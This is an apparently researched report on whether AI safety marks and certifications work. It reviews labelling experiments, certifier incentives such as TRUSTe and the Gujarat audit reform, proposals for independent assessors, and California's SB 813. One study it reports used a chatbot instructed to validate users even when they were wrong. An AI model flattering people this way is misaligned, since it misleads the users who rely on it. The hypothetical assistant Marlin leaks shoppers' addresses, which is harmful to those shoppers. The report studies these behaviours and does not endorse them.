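Changing a single word also has little effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people a description of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then had them read about AI that helps drivers plan routes, park and steer. The choice of word made no detectable difference to how much participants blamed the AI for a bad outcome, how confident they would feel using it or whether they intended to use it.

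The choice of word made a difference on two of eight questions about accepting the technology. "Trustworthy" raised the odds of a higher rating by about 60% for whether the AI cares about people's well-being (p = 0.003) and by about 40% for whether it would be easy to learn to use (p = 0.048). With eight questions, the second result could easily be chance. The first is stronger, but the description of trustworthy AI said it should care about ethical norms, so participants may have repeated what they had read. Everyone saw one of the two words, so the experiment can't show how either compares with no label.

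### What people do

People's stated trust can differ from their behaviour, and few studies measure both. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to let an adviser invest. One group had a certified human adviser, and three had a robo-adviser, an AI system that invests on its own. For the first of these three groups, the robo-adviser came with no information about its quality. For the second, it came with a certificate from TÜV, an organisation Germans know for its car inspections. For the third, it came with formal verification, a mathematical proof that software has a stated property for every possible input.

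| Robo-adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Tausch and colleagues still see the higher median as a hint that verification may affect people without their noticing, changing their investments but not their answers about trust.

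The evidence for this is weak. People's investments varied so much that, with about 130 participants per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences in means of about €11,000 or more. The observed difference of about €4,300 between the first and last rows could be chance or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. Participants also had none of their own money at risk.

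Verification did make people more confident that they understood the adviser. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 2.95 out of 5 without any information to 3.30 with verification. The study didn't test whether they understood it better.

A much larger experiment directly measured an AI system's influence, though it used warnings instead of safety marks. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. Some participants saw no banner above the chat, and some saw only a notice that the chatbot was AI. Others read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these also read that this could harm relationships and well-being.

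The notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people less likely to want to use the chatbot again. But the warnings did not detectably change how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends.

The warnings may have had a small benefit, because the margins of error allow for a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt. If Ibrahim and colleagues had asked only about trust, the warnings would have looked like a modest success. A poor grade on an AI label might likewise put some people off a system without protecting those who use it anyway.

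### Why the results conflict

One possible explanation is who issued the mark. Wischnewski and colleagues found an effect only among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. But a certificate from TÜV, which is well known in Germany, had no effect on trust in the robo-adviser, while the label from an unnamed foundation raised trust in MyJob. A familiar issuer may help, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient.

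The evidence on stakes is also mixed. Scharowski and colleagues found larger effects when more was at stake, but their participants chose their own scenarios and started with less trust in the high-stakes ones, which left more room for trust to rise. De Almeida and colleagues assigned the stakes at random and found that the level of stakes made no difference.

Some researchers propose a "trust tipping point", an idea from research on seals for websites. As Tausch and colleagues describe it, a label raises trust only if a system seems less trustworthy than some threshold. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) gives a different version, in which labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems.

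Neither version easily explains why the two largest tests of certification conflict. Without a certificate, people rated the robo-adviser at 3.16 on a scale from 1 to 5 and system A at 4.27 on a scale from 1 to 7. Both ratings are just above the midpoint, yet the certificate raised trust in only one case. This comparison is rough because the questionnaires differed.

People may also ignore a label once they can see results. Tausch and colleagues later told participants that their adviser had either gained 10% a year for five years or lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, even though the researchers said market conditions were partly responsible. One good or bad outcome therefore affected trust far more than a mathematical proof did. This could explain why a label's influence fades with experience, but not why the certificates had no effect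 on trust before participants learned the outcome.

A certificate might make a failure more damaging by raising expectations. The vendor OwnYourAI summarises research in which unreliable AI lost more trust if it was certified. Tausch and colleagues looked for this effect and found no clear difference between the advisers.

The wording of the labels may explain more than any of these factors. Participants in the third MyJob experiment read that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI before rating how much they trusted it. Participants shown the certified robo-adviser read that TÜV had checked its processes, but also that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". If this caveat cancelled the certificate's effect, a certifier who describes the scope of a mark honestly may have less influence than one who doesn't. An experiment could test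 this by showing the same certificate with and without the caveat.

### Whether trust follows quality

Supporters claim that marks inform the public. To do so, a mark has to make people trust safe systems more than unsafe ones, which depends on how the certifier awards it as well as how people respond to it. Suppose a safe system gets the mark with probability *s*, an unsafe one gets it with probability *u*, and people trust a marked system *e* points more than an unmarked one. The mark widens the average gap in trust between safe and unsafe systems by (*s* − *u*) × *e*.

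Under CS-7, a version of Marlin that leaks once in 2,000 attempts passes 96% of the time, and one that leaks once in 500 passes 7%. If *e* is 0.79 points, the effect on trust in system A's competence, the mark would widen the gap in trust between the two versions by about 0.7 points. If Halden used a test so easy that both versions always passed, trust in each would rise by 0.79 points and the gap would not change. A survey of trust in marked products would show the same increase with either test.

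In most of these experiments, *s* and *u* were equal. Pfeuffer assigned the traffic lights at random, and MyJob was an invented system with no real quality for a label to reflect. This was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the label. The experiments show that people will sometimes follow a label, which is necessary for calibration, but they would follow a false one just as readily. For example, in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to perform better with an ordinary computer mouse when the researchers called it AI-assisted, but their performance didn't change.

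Well-informed people would also respond more strongly to a mark backed by a stricter test, but two experiments give little sign that people do this. In the second MyJob experiment, the longer label raised trust in competence by 0.55 points more than the short one, even though it added a list of principles rather than a harder test. In the robo-adviser experiment, a proof covering every possible input earned no more trust than a certificate for good processes.

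A study of calibration would have to vary several things independently:

- how safe the system really is, for example by giving some participants a version of Marlin that leaks far more often
- whether the system has a mark
- how strict the certifier is, and whether participants know this
- how much of the system's performance participants can see for themselves

Participants would need to risk losing something, such as part of their payment, if they relied on a system that failed. The researchers would then check whether marks widened the gap between how often participants used the safe version and how often they used the unsafe one. Such a study would be expensive because it would need many participants. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 800 people when comparing a group that sees a mark with one that doesn't. Detecting an equally large change in the gap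 between safe and unsafe systems takes about four times as many, or 3,200.

### Professional buyers

Most of these participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, whereas Marlin's customers are companies. Tausch and colleagues suggest that people who buy robo-advisers for banks might value formal verification more because they understand it better. Professional buyers can also check what a certificate covers and may have to justify the purchase to their employer.

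Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom had built AI models, and showed them labels for two image-recognition models. The labels resembled the EU's energy labels and summarised each model's performance and resource use. One interviewee compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine, and another liked being able to decide immediately. The interviewees' trust depended mainly on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer was, and they disagreed about whether developers should certify themselves. The labels did not cover safety, and interviews can't measure how much a label affects purchases.

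Expertise may make people respond more strongly to labels. In Pfeuffer's experiment, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI gave higher trust ratings than others to products with a green light and lower ratings to those with a red one. If professionals behave the same way, an accurate mark will help them more and an inaccurate one will mislead them more, unless they check what it covers. Pfeuffer warns that less knowledgeable participants' ratings may already have been so low that a red light could hardly lower them further.

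An experiment could test whether purchasing staff check what a certificate covers. Each participant would choose between two products with the same seal, one of which has a certificate that excludes the intended use. The share who notice the exclusion would also indicate how many buyers understand certificates. In the model of two competing AI firms, that number determines whether reliability is profitable.

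## Who pays the certifier and who checks it

Corrie chooses and pays its certifier. If Halden refuses Marlin a mark, Corrie may take its next product, and the surveillance fees that come with it, to a more lenient certifier. Retailers could counter this pressure by valuing only the marks of strict certifiers, but two of the experiments on AI labels found little evidence that people respond to how demanding a test is.

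Suppose 200 developers apply to Halden, half of them with safe systems, and Halden earns $10,000 for each certificate it issues. A strict test that passes 95% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones yields 100 certificates and $1 million. A lenient test that passes the same share of safe systems but 30% of unsafe ones yields 125 certificates and $1.25 million. Choosing the strict test therefore reduces Halden's income by a fifth, and that test probably costs more to run. Edelman (2006) similarly argued that certifiers of websites are particularly unlikely to set tough rules if they earn a fee for every certificate and nothing for a refusal.

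### What a profit-seeking certifier reveals

Even an honest certifier may earn more by telling buyers very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose, for example, that products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, spread evenly, and cost nothing to make. Buyers assume that a product without a mark is worthless. If Halden gives every applicant a mark, marked products sell for the average value of 50, so Halden can charge almost 50 and every seller will pay. If Halden instead publishes the exact value of each applicant's product, its most profitable fee is 50, which only the better half of sellers will pay. Halden then earns an average of 25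 per product, when it could earn almost twice as much from the mark that gives buyers no information.

Real buyers are less suspicious of unmarked products than the buyers in Lizzeri's model, so a real certifier couldn't charge as much for revealing so little. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Full disclosure is less likely if buyers can't tell a demanding certifier from a lenient one, since certifiers would then compete mainly to please applicants.

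In a later model, *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that a certifier gives sellers more reason to improve their products even when it reveals only part of what it knows. Quality still stays below the level that fully informed buyers would get.

Publishing only a pass isn't always a sign of a profit motive, either. According to *Coarse Grades*, a paper on certification, private certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact test results confidential. But the US government's voluntary ENERGY STAR label also shows only a pass, while its compulsory EnergyGuide label gives figures for energy use and cost. A likely reason is that makers of mediocre products would decline a voluntary label that gave exact figures. Halden might likewise lose applicants if it published the number of leaks in each test.

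### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe's privacy seal for websites is the best-documented case of a mark that failed in this way. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared sites with and without the seal among about half a million popular websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. The software also used a virtual computer to install each program a site offered and check for spyware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, classed sites that failed these tests as untrustworthy. He did the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau.

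| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Untrustworthy share of sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

The result for TRUSTe held after Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and type, and among sites with web forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. The good result for BBBOnLine is much less certain. It is based on three failures, the difference is not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate is in the opposite direction.

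TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that dubious sites could later buy the seal to benefit from it. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. This comparison relies on the assumption that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

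TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. That is compatible with Edelman's figures, because a site can improve and still be worse than average. TRUSTe's rules also didn't limit how much email a site sent or what software it offered, so some of the 50 sites may have complied with every rule, even though users who took the seal as a general sign of safety were misled.

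In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. In 2014 it took action against the seal provider TRUSTe, alleging that between 2006 and early 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it advertised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

BBBOnLine was stricter, requiring applicants to join a local branch of the Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The programme built up a backlog, issued only 631 seals and eventually closed to new applicants.

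### Who applies for the mark

How much buyers can learn from a mark depends on both the test and who applies. Suppose Halden passes 95% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. If 100 safe and 100 unsafe systems apply, 95 safe and 30 unsafe ones pass, so 76% of marked systems are safe. If 60 safe and 140 unsafe systems apply, 57 safe and 42 unsafe ones pass, so only 58% of marked systems are safe, even with the same test.

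Unsafe developers may well apply more often, because they have more to gain. In the earlier example of a market with trusted marks, the mark raised an unsafe developer's profit by 60 before fees and a safe developer's by 20. In the next table, half of all systems on the market are safe, and the share of developers who apply varies.

| Safe developers who apply | Unsafe developers who apply | Marked systems that are safe | Unmarked systems that are safe |
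|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 38% |
| 30% | 70% | 58% | 48% |
| 20% | 80% | 44% | 52% |

In the last row, a buyer would be better off choosing an unmarked system. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that, in general, a mark is evidence of safety only if the share of safe products that carry it is larger than the share of unsafe products that do. With Halden's pass rates, this condition fails once unsafe developers are more than about 3.2 times as likely to apply as safe ones.

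A better test makes the mark much less sensitive to who applies. If Halden passed only 5% of unsafe systems, 89% of marked systems would be safe even if 70% of applicants were unsafe. But the certifier has to pay for the better test and loses the fees.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing assessors' incentives can make them more honest comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a reform of these audits on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

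Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about $480, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, which suggests that auditors were not taking all the measurements. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee of about $900.
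- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' best earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the other plants, where auditors weren't expecting it. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors at these plants reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, while the engineers found that 41% were. Auditors put 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

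The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the reform applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think the cuts came from the dirtiest plants because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Accurate audits changed behaviour where a bad result had serious consequences. By a tentative estimate, the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

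The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the changes support each other. For example, if rechecks were the only change, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency, and if a higher fee were the only change, they could easily pocket it or pass it back to the client.

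In January 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of environmental auditors, a fee set in advance and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. India's 2025 national rules also assign auditors at random, Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in the rules' transparency and division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

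A chimney is easier to audit than an AI system because engineers using the same instrument should get similar readings, which they can compare with a numerical legal limit. Evaluators of Marlin might use different tricks and disagree about what counts as a leak. The Gujarat reform is therefore most relevant to marks with a fixed test, such as CS-7, and less relevant to broad judgements about whether a company manages its risks well.

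### Checking the certifier

Accreditation is the usual way to address doubts about a certifier, and ISO/IEC 42006 now gives accreditors specific rules for AI. Accreditation can exclude certifiers who lack the skills or staff for the job, but it might not detect one that favors certain clients. Gujarat's auditors had to meet technical standards, and the regulator recertified them every two years and could strike them off for false reports. They knew how to measure pollution but had a financial reason not to do it accurately. Similarly, an accreditor who reviews Halden's procedures and watches a few assessments might not notice that Halden is lenient with its largest clients.

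The British government has concentrated on competence. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted more than 524 companies in the UK market for AI assurance, which means assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy. The market was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but independent assessors made up a relatively small part of it. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* lists the problems the department heard about, including uneven quality, a shortage of skills and poor access to information.

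The UK government's AI assurance roadmap considers three ways to raise quality: certifying the people who do the work, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It treats the first as the most promising for the near term, according to BABL AI's *UK Roadmap Targets Quality, Skills, and Innovation*. The government committed to a skills framework, a fund for new assessment methods, and a consortium that would work towards an AI assurance profession. The OECD's entry on the *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) puts the fund at £11 million. By June 2026 BCS, the professional body for computing, was leading the work on the profession, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. Better-trained assessors would make fewer honest mistakes. None of the three commitments changes who chooses and pays assessors, though assessors would risk losing their membership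 if the profession could expel them.

Rechecks directly test whether the verdicts are right. A second laboratory could repeat CS-7 on a random fifth of the systems Halden has certified. If Halden had wrongly passed ten systems in a year, the sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one. The laboratory would have to test the same version that Halden saw and use fresh attempts that Corrie had not trained Marlin to resist. It could confirm the version by comparing hashes of the software and weights. A recheck doubles the cost of each assessment it covers, and it can't show that CS-7 tests the wrong thing. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the recheckers might eventually collude with the auditors.

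Edelman proposes making certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates, so it bore little of the cost of its mistakes. Liability would give Halden a reason to refuse doubtful applicants even if it lost their fees. The standard of care matters because even an honest test can give the wrong result. A version of Marlin that leaks once in 500 attempts has a 7% chance of passing CS-7, and a certifier that had to pay for every such case would charge more or stop certifying. Liability deters a certifier only up to the value of its assets and insurance. If a system certified by a small company caused a $1 billion disaster, the company would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims.

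A cheaper measure, which Edelman also suggests, is for regulators to collect and publish complaints about certified products, as the US government does for airlines. This would have shown much sooner that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints and required no changes. It works only for harm that customers notice, so it would reveal little about Marlin's leaks.

### Changing who chooses and pays

Halden could charge the same fee whether an applicant passes or fails. In the example at the start of this section, that would remove the $250,000 reward for leniency, but Corrie could still take its next product elsewhere. If Halden charged per attempt, it would earn more by failing applicants who could afford to try again.

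To stop Corrie from shopping around, someone else has to choose the certifier. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would rotate assessors between companies after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

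Koivula and Tlaie cite the warning of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. A common fund would remove that kind of conflict of interest. They acknowledge that others would remain, because assessors may own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one. The companies would also still supply most of the money. If contributions were voluntary, they could threaten to stop paying after a harsh report, although a single company would have less influence over a fund than over an assessor it had hired.

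The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits. The federation argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. This is slightly too strong, since government bodies such as AISI also test models, but it describes most private assessment.

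The proposal relies on private auditors partly because of recent US Supreme Court decisions, which the federation says have reduced federal agencies' independence and weakened their role as neutral experts. This is a problem for its own plan, because the clearinghouse would also be under direct government oversight. The opt-in fees are another weak point, because a company that expected a bad result could stay out. Its products would then look no different from those of a company that had never heard of the scheme, unless buyers or the law penalised it for staying out.

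Random assignment is also harder with few assessors. If only three firms can evaluate the most capable models, each will expect to work with the same few developers again and may not want to offend them. Developers may also hesitate to open their systems to an assessor they didn't choose. A new assessor needs time to understand a complicated company, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. Longer assignments would also give the assessor more time to become close to the client.

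Even a well-paid, neutral assessor can be told to check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The same concern applies to proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that a government would designate or license. Independence would make their verdicts more honest, but someone would still have to decide which risks they examine and what happens after a bad result.

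### When the government is the certifier

A government laboratory funded by taxes doesn't lose a client when it refuses a mark, but it answers to politicians, who may want the country's AI companies to succeed or want to avoid bad news before an election. Recent events at the US government's AI testing centre show how political pressure can affect its work. The centre evaluates models and doesn't issue marks, but a government certifier would face similar pressures.

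The centre belongs to the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June 2026 Trump administration officials told it to pause its public reports on AI models while they put a new executive order into effect, according to press reports summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned the following month after three months in the job; his predecessor had lasted only days.

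Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the head of its science office and the national cyber director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, cites two anonymous former government officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research.

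Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or that officials might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Neither the reports nor the anonymous sources show that anyone has changed a finding, but the centre has stopped publishing, so outsiders can't check. In Gujarat, the researchers discovered the false readings by comparing auditors' reports with independent measurements, and nobody can do that with secret results.

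A government certifier would be in a stronger position if it had a legal duty to publish its verdicts and a director whom politicians couldn't easily dismiss. It would also need enough money to do the tests itself. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A single AI company would pay at least that much into the fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose.

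## What the law attaches to a mark

A government can influence safety marks without issuing any, by attaching legal consequences to marks private certifiers grant. Suppose Marlin gives a shopper's address to a stranger and the shopper sues Corrie. The law could treat Halden's certificate in any of these ways, listed from weakest effect to strongest.

| Legal effect | What the certificate does | Example |
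|---|---|---|
| None | It informs buyers and nothing else | Nemko's AI Trust Mark |
| Evidence | Corrie can show it to the court, which decides how much it counts | California's SB 813, as signed in 2026 |
| Presumption | The court assumes that Corrie took reasonable care unless the shopper produces evidence against this | SB 813, as amended in May 2025 |
| Protection from liability | The claim fails unless Corrie acted intentionally | SB 813, as of March 2025 |
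| Condition of sale | Corrie can't sell Marlin without it | CE marking for high-risk AI in the EU |

One California bill moved from the fourth row of the table to the second in about a year and a half, and the arguments over it cover most of the rows.

### Marks without legal effect

A mark with no legal effect is easy to start and correct. If CS-7 misses a common trick, its authors can change it without disrupting any court or regulator that relied on the old version. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned lawmakers against creating expectations too early about what rules should exist and who should certify that companies are making a good-faith effort. But a mark with no legal effect depends entirely on buyers.

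Trademark and consumer law still apply if someone uses the mark falsely. Halden can register its seal as a trademark and sue a company that displays it without permission. American law has a special category for such seals, the certification mark. The owner can lose the registration if it doesn't control how others use the mark, sells the certified products itself, or refuses to certify a product that meets the standard. Under EU consumer law, displaying a trust mark without authorisation is always an unfair practice. In the US, the FTC can act against deceptive claims, as it did over TRUSTe's missing rechecks. It could presumably also object if Corrie used a genuine certificate for its management system to suggest that someone had tested Marlin. None of these rules helps a shopper who relied on an authentic mark from a weak test, unless someone described the test falsely.

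### Evidence, presumption and protection

Under California's general rule, people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. A certificate from Halden is one piece of evidence that Corrie took care, and the dispute is over how much weight a court should give it.

The Consumer Attorneys of California think courts should simply weigh the certificate. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), they point out that courts already consider whether a company followed industry standards. Following a good standard helps the company's defence, but the victim can still win if the standard is poor. The disadvantage for Corrie is that it can't know in advance how much weight a court will give the certificate. An assessment can also help the victim, for example if Halden's report listed the fault and Corrie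 didn't fix it.

A presumption gives Corrie more certainty and means courts don't have to examine CS-7 again in every case. But it makes a claim harder for the shopper, who has to find evidence against Corrie when the company holds most of it. The EU's presumption of conformity is similar, except that it concerns regulators' requirements instead of claims for damages.

Protection from liability is the most far-reaching of these legal effects. It would give developers a strong reason to accept outside checks they might otherwise avoid, but less reason to do anything the checks don't cover. An example shows how these two effects are connected. Suppose Marlin's leaks do $1 million of harm to shoppers each year, and that without a certificate Corrie would have to pay 80% of this in damages. A filter that costs $200,000 a year would halve the harm, but CS-7 doesn't require one. Suppose also that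 a certificate reduces the share of the harm Corrie has to pay for, as in the second column.

| Effect of the certificate | Share of harm Corrie pays for | Does the filter save Corrie money? | Corrie's yearly cost, including any filter | Yearly harm to shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | Yes | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Evidence | 60% | Yes | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Presumption | 30% | No | $300,000 | $1 million |
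| Protection | 0% | No | $0 | $1 million |

Before fees, the certificate is worth $100,000 a year to Corrie if the law treats it as evidence, $300,000 if it creates a presumption and $600,000 if it gives full protection. A stronger legal effect would therefore attract more applicants. But with a presumption or full protection, the filter no longer pays for itself and the harm to shoppers doubles.

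The result changes if CS-7 requires the filter. Corrie would then have to buy it even with full protection from liability, and shoppers would suffer the lower amount of harm, although nobody would compensate them for that harm. Protection from liability works well only if the standard covers every precaution worth taking. Liability gives developers a reason to look for precautions that the standard omits.

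According to the Senate committee's analysis, no certification process can anticipate every risk from complex systems in open-ended environments, and certified developers would do little beyond the minimum. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the March 2025 version of the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. Companies would also have had a reason not to investigate certified products, since ignorance would make it harder to show that they had caused harm intentionally.

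### A mark as a condition of sale

Developers can decline a mark under any of the arrangements described so far. A law that forbids selling an AI system without one also applies to developers who would never have applied for it, which matters most to bystanders.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 for compulsory third-party testing of the most capable AI models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes his essay, which compares these models to cars, airplanes and drugs. A qualified third party would have to test each model above some threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that did badly. In 2024, Anthropic expected that some form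 of testing would eventually be compulsory, but thought it was not yet obvious which standards would be appropriate.

Mistakes do more harm under such a rule because a wrong refusal keeps a safe product off the market. A shortage of assessors also delays every release. The California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards and enough resources for complex audits. They were opposing a bill, so they had an interest in saying this, but the British government found similar gaps. Compulsory tests can also favour established companies, though a high computing threshold would exempt most small ones.

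A law can make a mark a condition of sale without replacing liability. American carmakers must certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but compliance doesn't exempt them from claims for damages. Under a similar rule, Corrie would need the mark to sell Marlin and would still have a reason to buy the filter.

### How SB 813 lost its legal reward

State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally covered how long occupational therapists must keep client records. A March 2025 amendment turned it into a bill about private certifiers of AI, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official digests of the bill's versions.

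| Version | Who would assess AI | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | MROs designated by the state's Attorney General | A defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The same | A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Independent verification organisations (IVOs) designated by a new state commission | None |
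| June 2026 | Auditors and IVOs, using two tiers of standards written by the commission | None |
| Signed, September 2026 | IVOs designated by a state agency | An audit is relevant evidence |

After the Senate committee's criticism, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that covered only developers. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill in this form. By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption.

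Fathom sponsored the bill and supported it throughout. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) quotes Fathom's argument that IVOs, unlike fixed regulation, could adjust their oversight as technology and risks changed. Fathom cited LEED and the private board that writes American accounting standards as precedents. It also had a stake in the outcome, having estimated in 2025 that only a handful of entities, itself included, were qualified to become MROs.

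The Chamber of Commerce opposed the 2025 version because it thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers. It also objected that terms such as "heightened care" had no objective criteria and that the bill excluded industry from the certifying bodies. In July 2026 its position was "oppose unless amended", and it mainly objected to the planned commission. It argued that the commission's seven members could not know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether those standards would be advisory or binding in practice.

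TechNet, another trade association, opposed the bill both with and without the legal reward. In January 2026, when the bill no longer included the reward, TechNet complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". Consumer groups had opposed the bill because of the reward. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute said that if an armed drone with certified AI accidentally brought down an airliner, the developer would escape liability. The legislature ended up closer to the consumer groups on this point, which left developers little reason to take part.

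By the end of August, after only a few months, legislators had removed both tiers of standards and the commission that was to write them. A "minimum compliance standard" would have tested whether a system met California's laws, and an "advanced safety standard" would have identified systems that did substantially better. Supporters liked the upper tier because it gave developers a credible way to show that they had exceeded the minimum, which is also why researchers like graded labels. TechNet warned that a Californian definition of exceeding the minimum would add to a patchwork of state schemes, since Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own.

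### What California enacted

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the task to California's Government Operations Agency. (GovBuddy's summary still describes the commission.) By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. It must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are not controlled by the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. This removes one reward for leniency, though developers would still choose their assessor.

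A designated IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information if it explains why.

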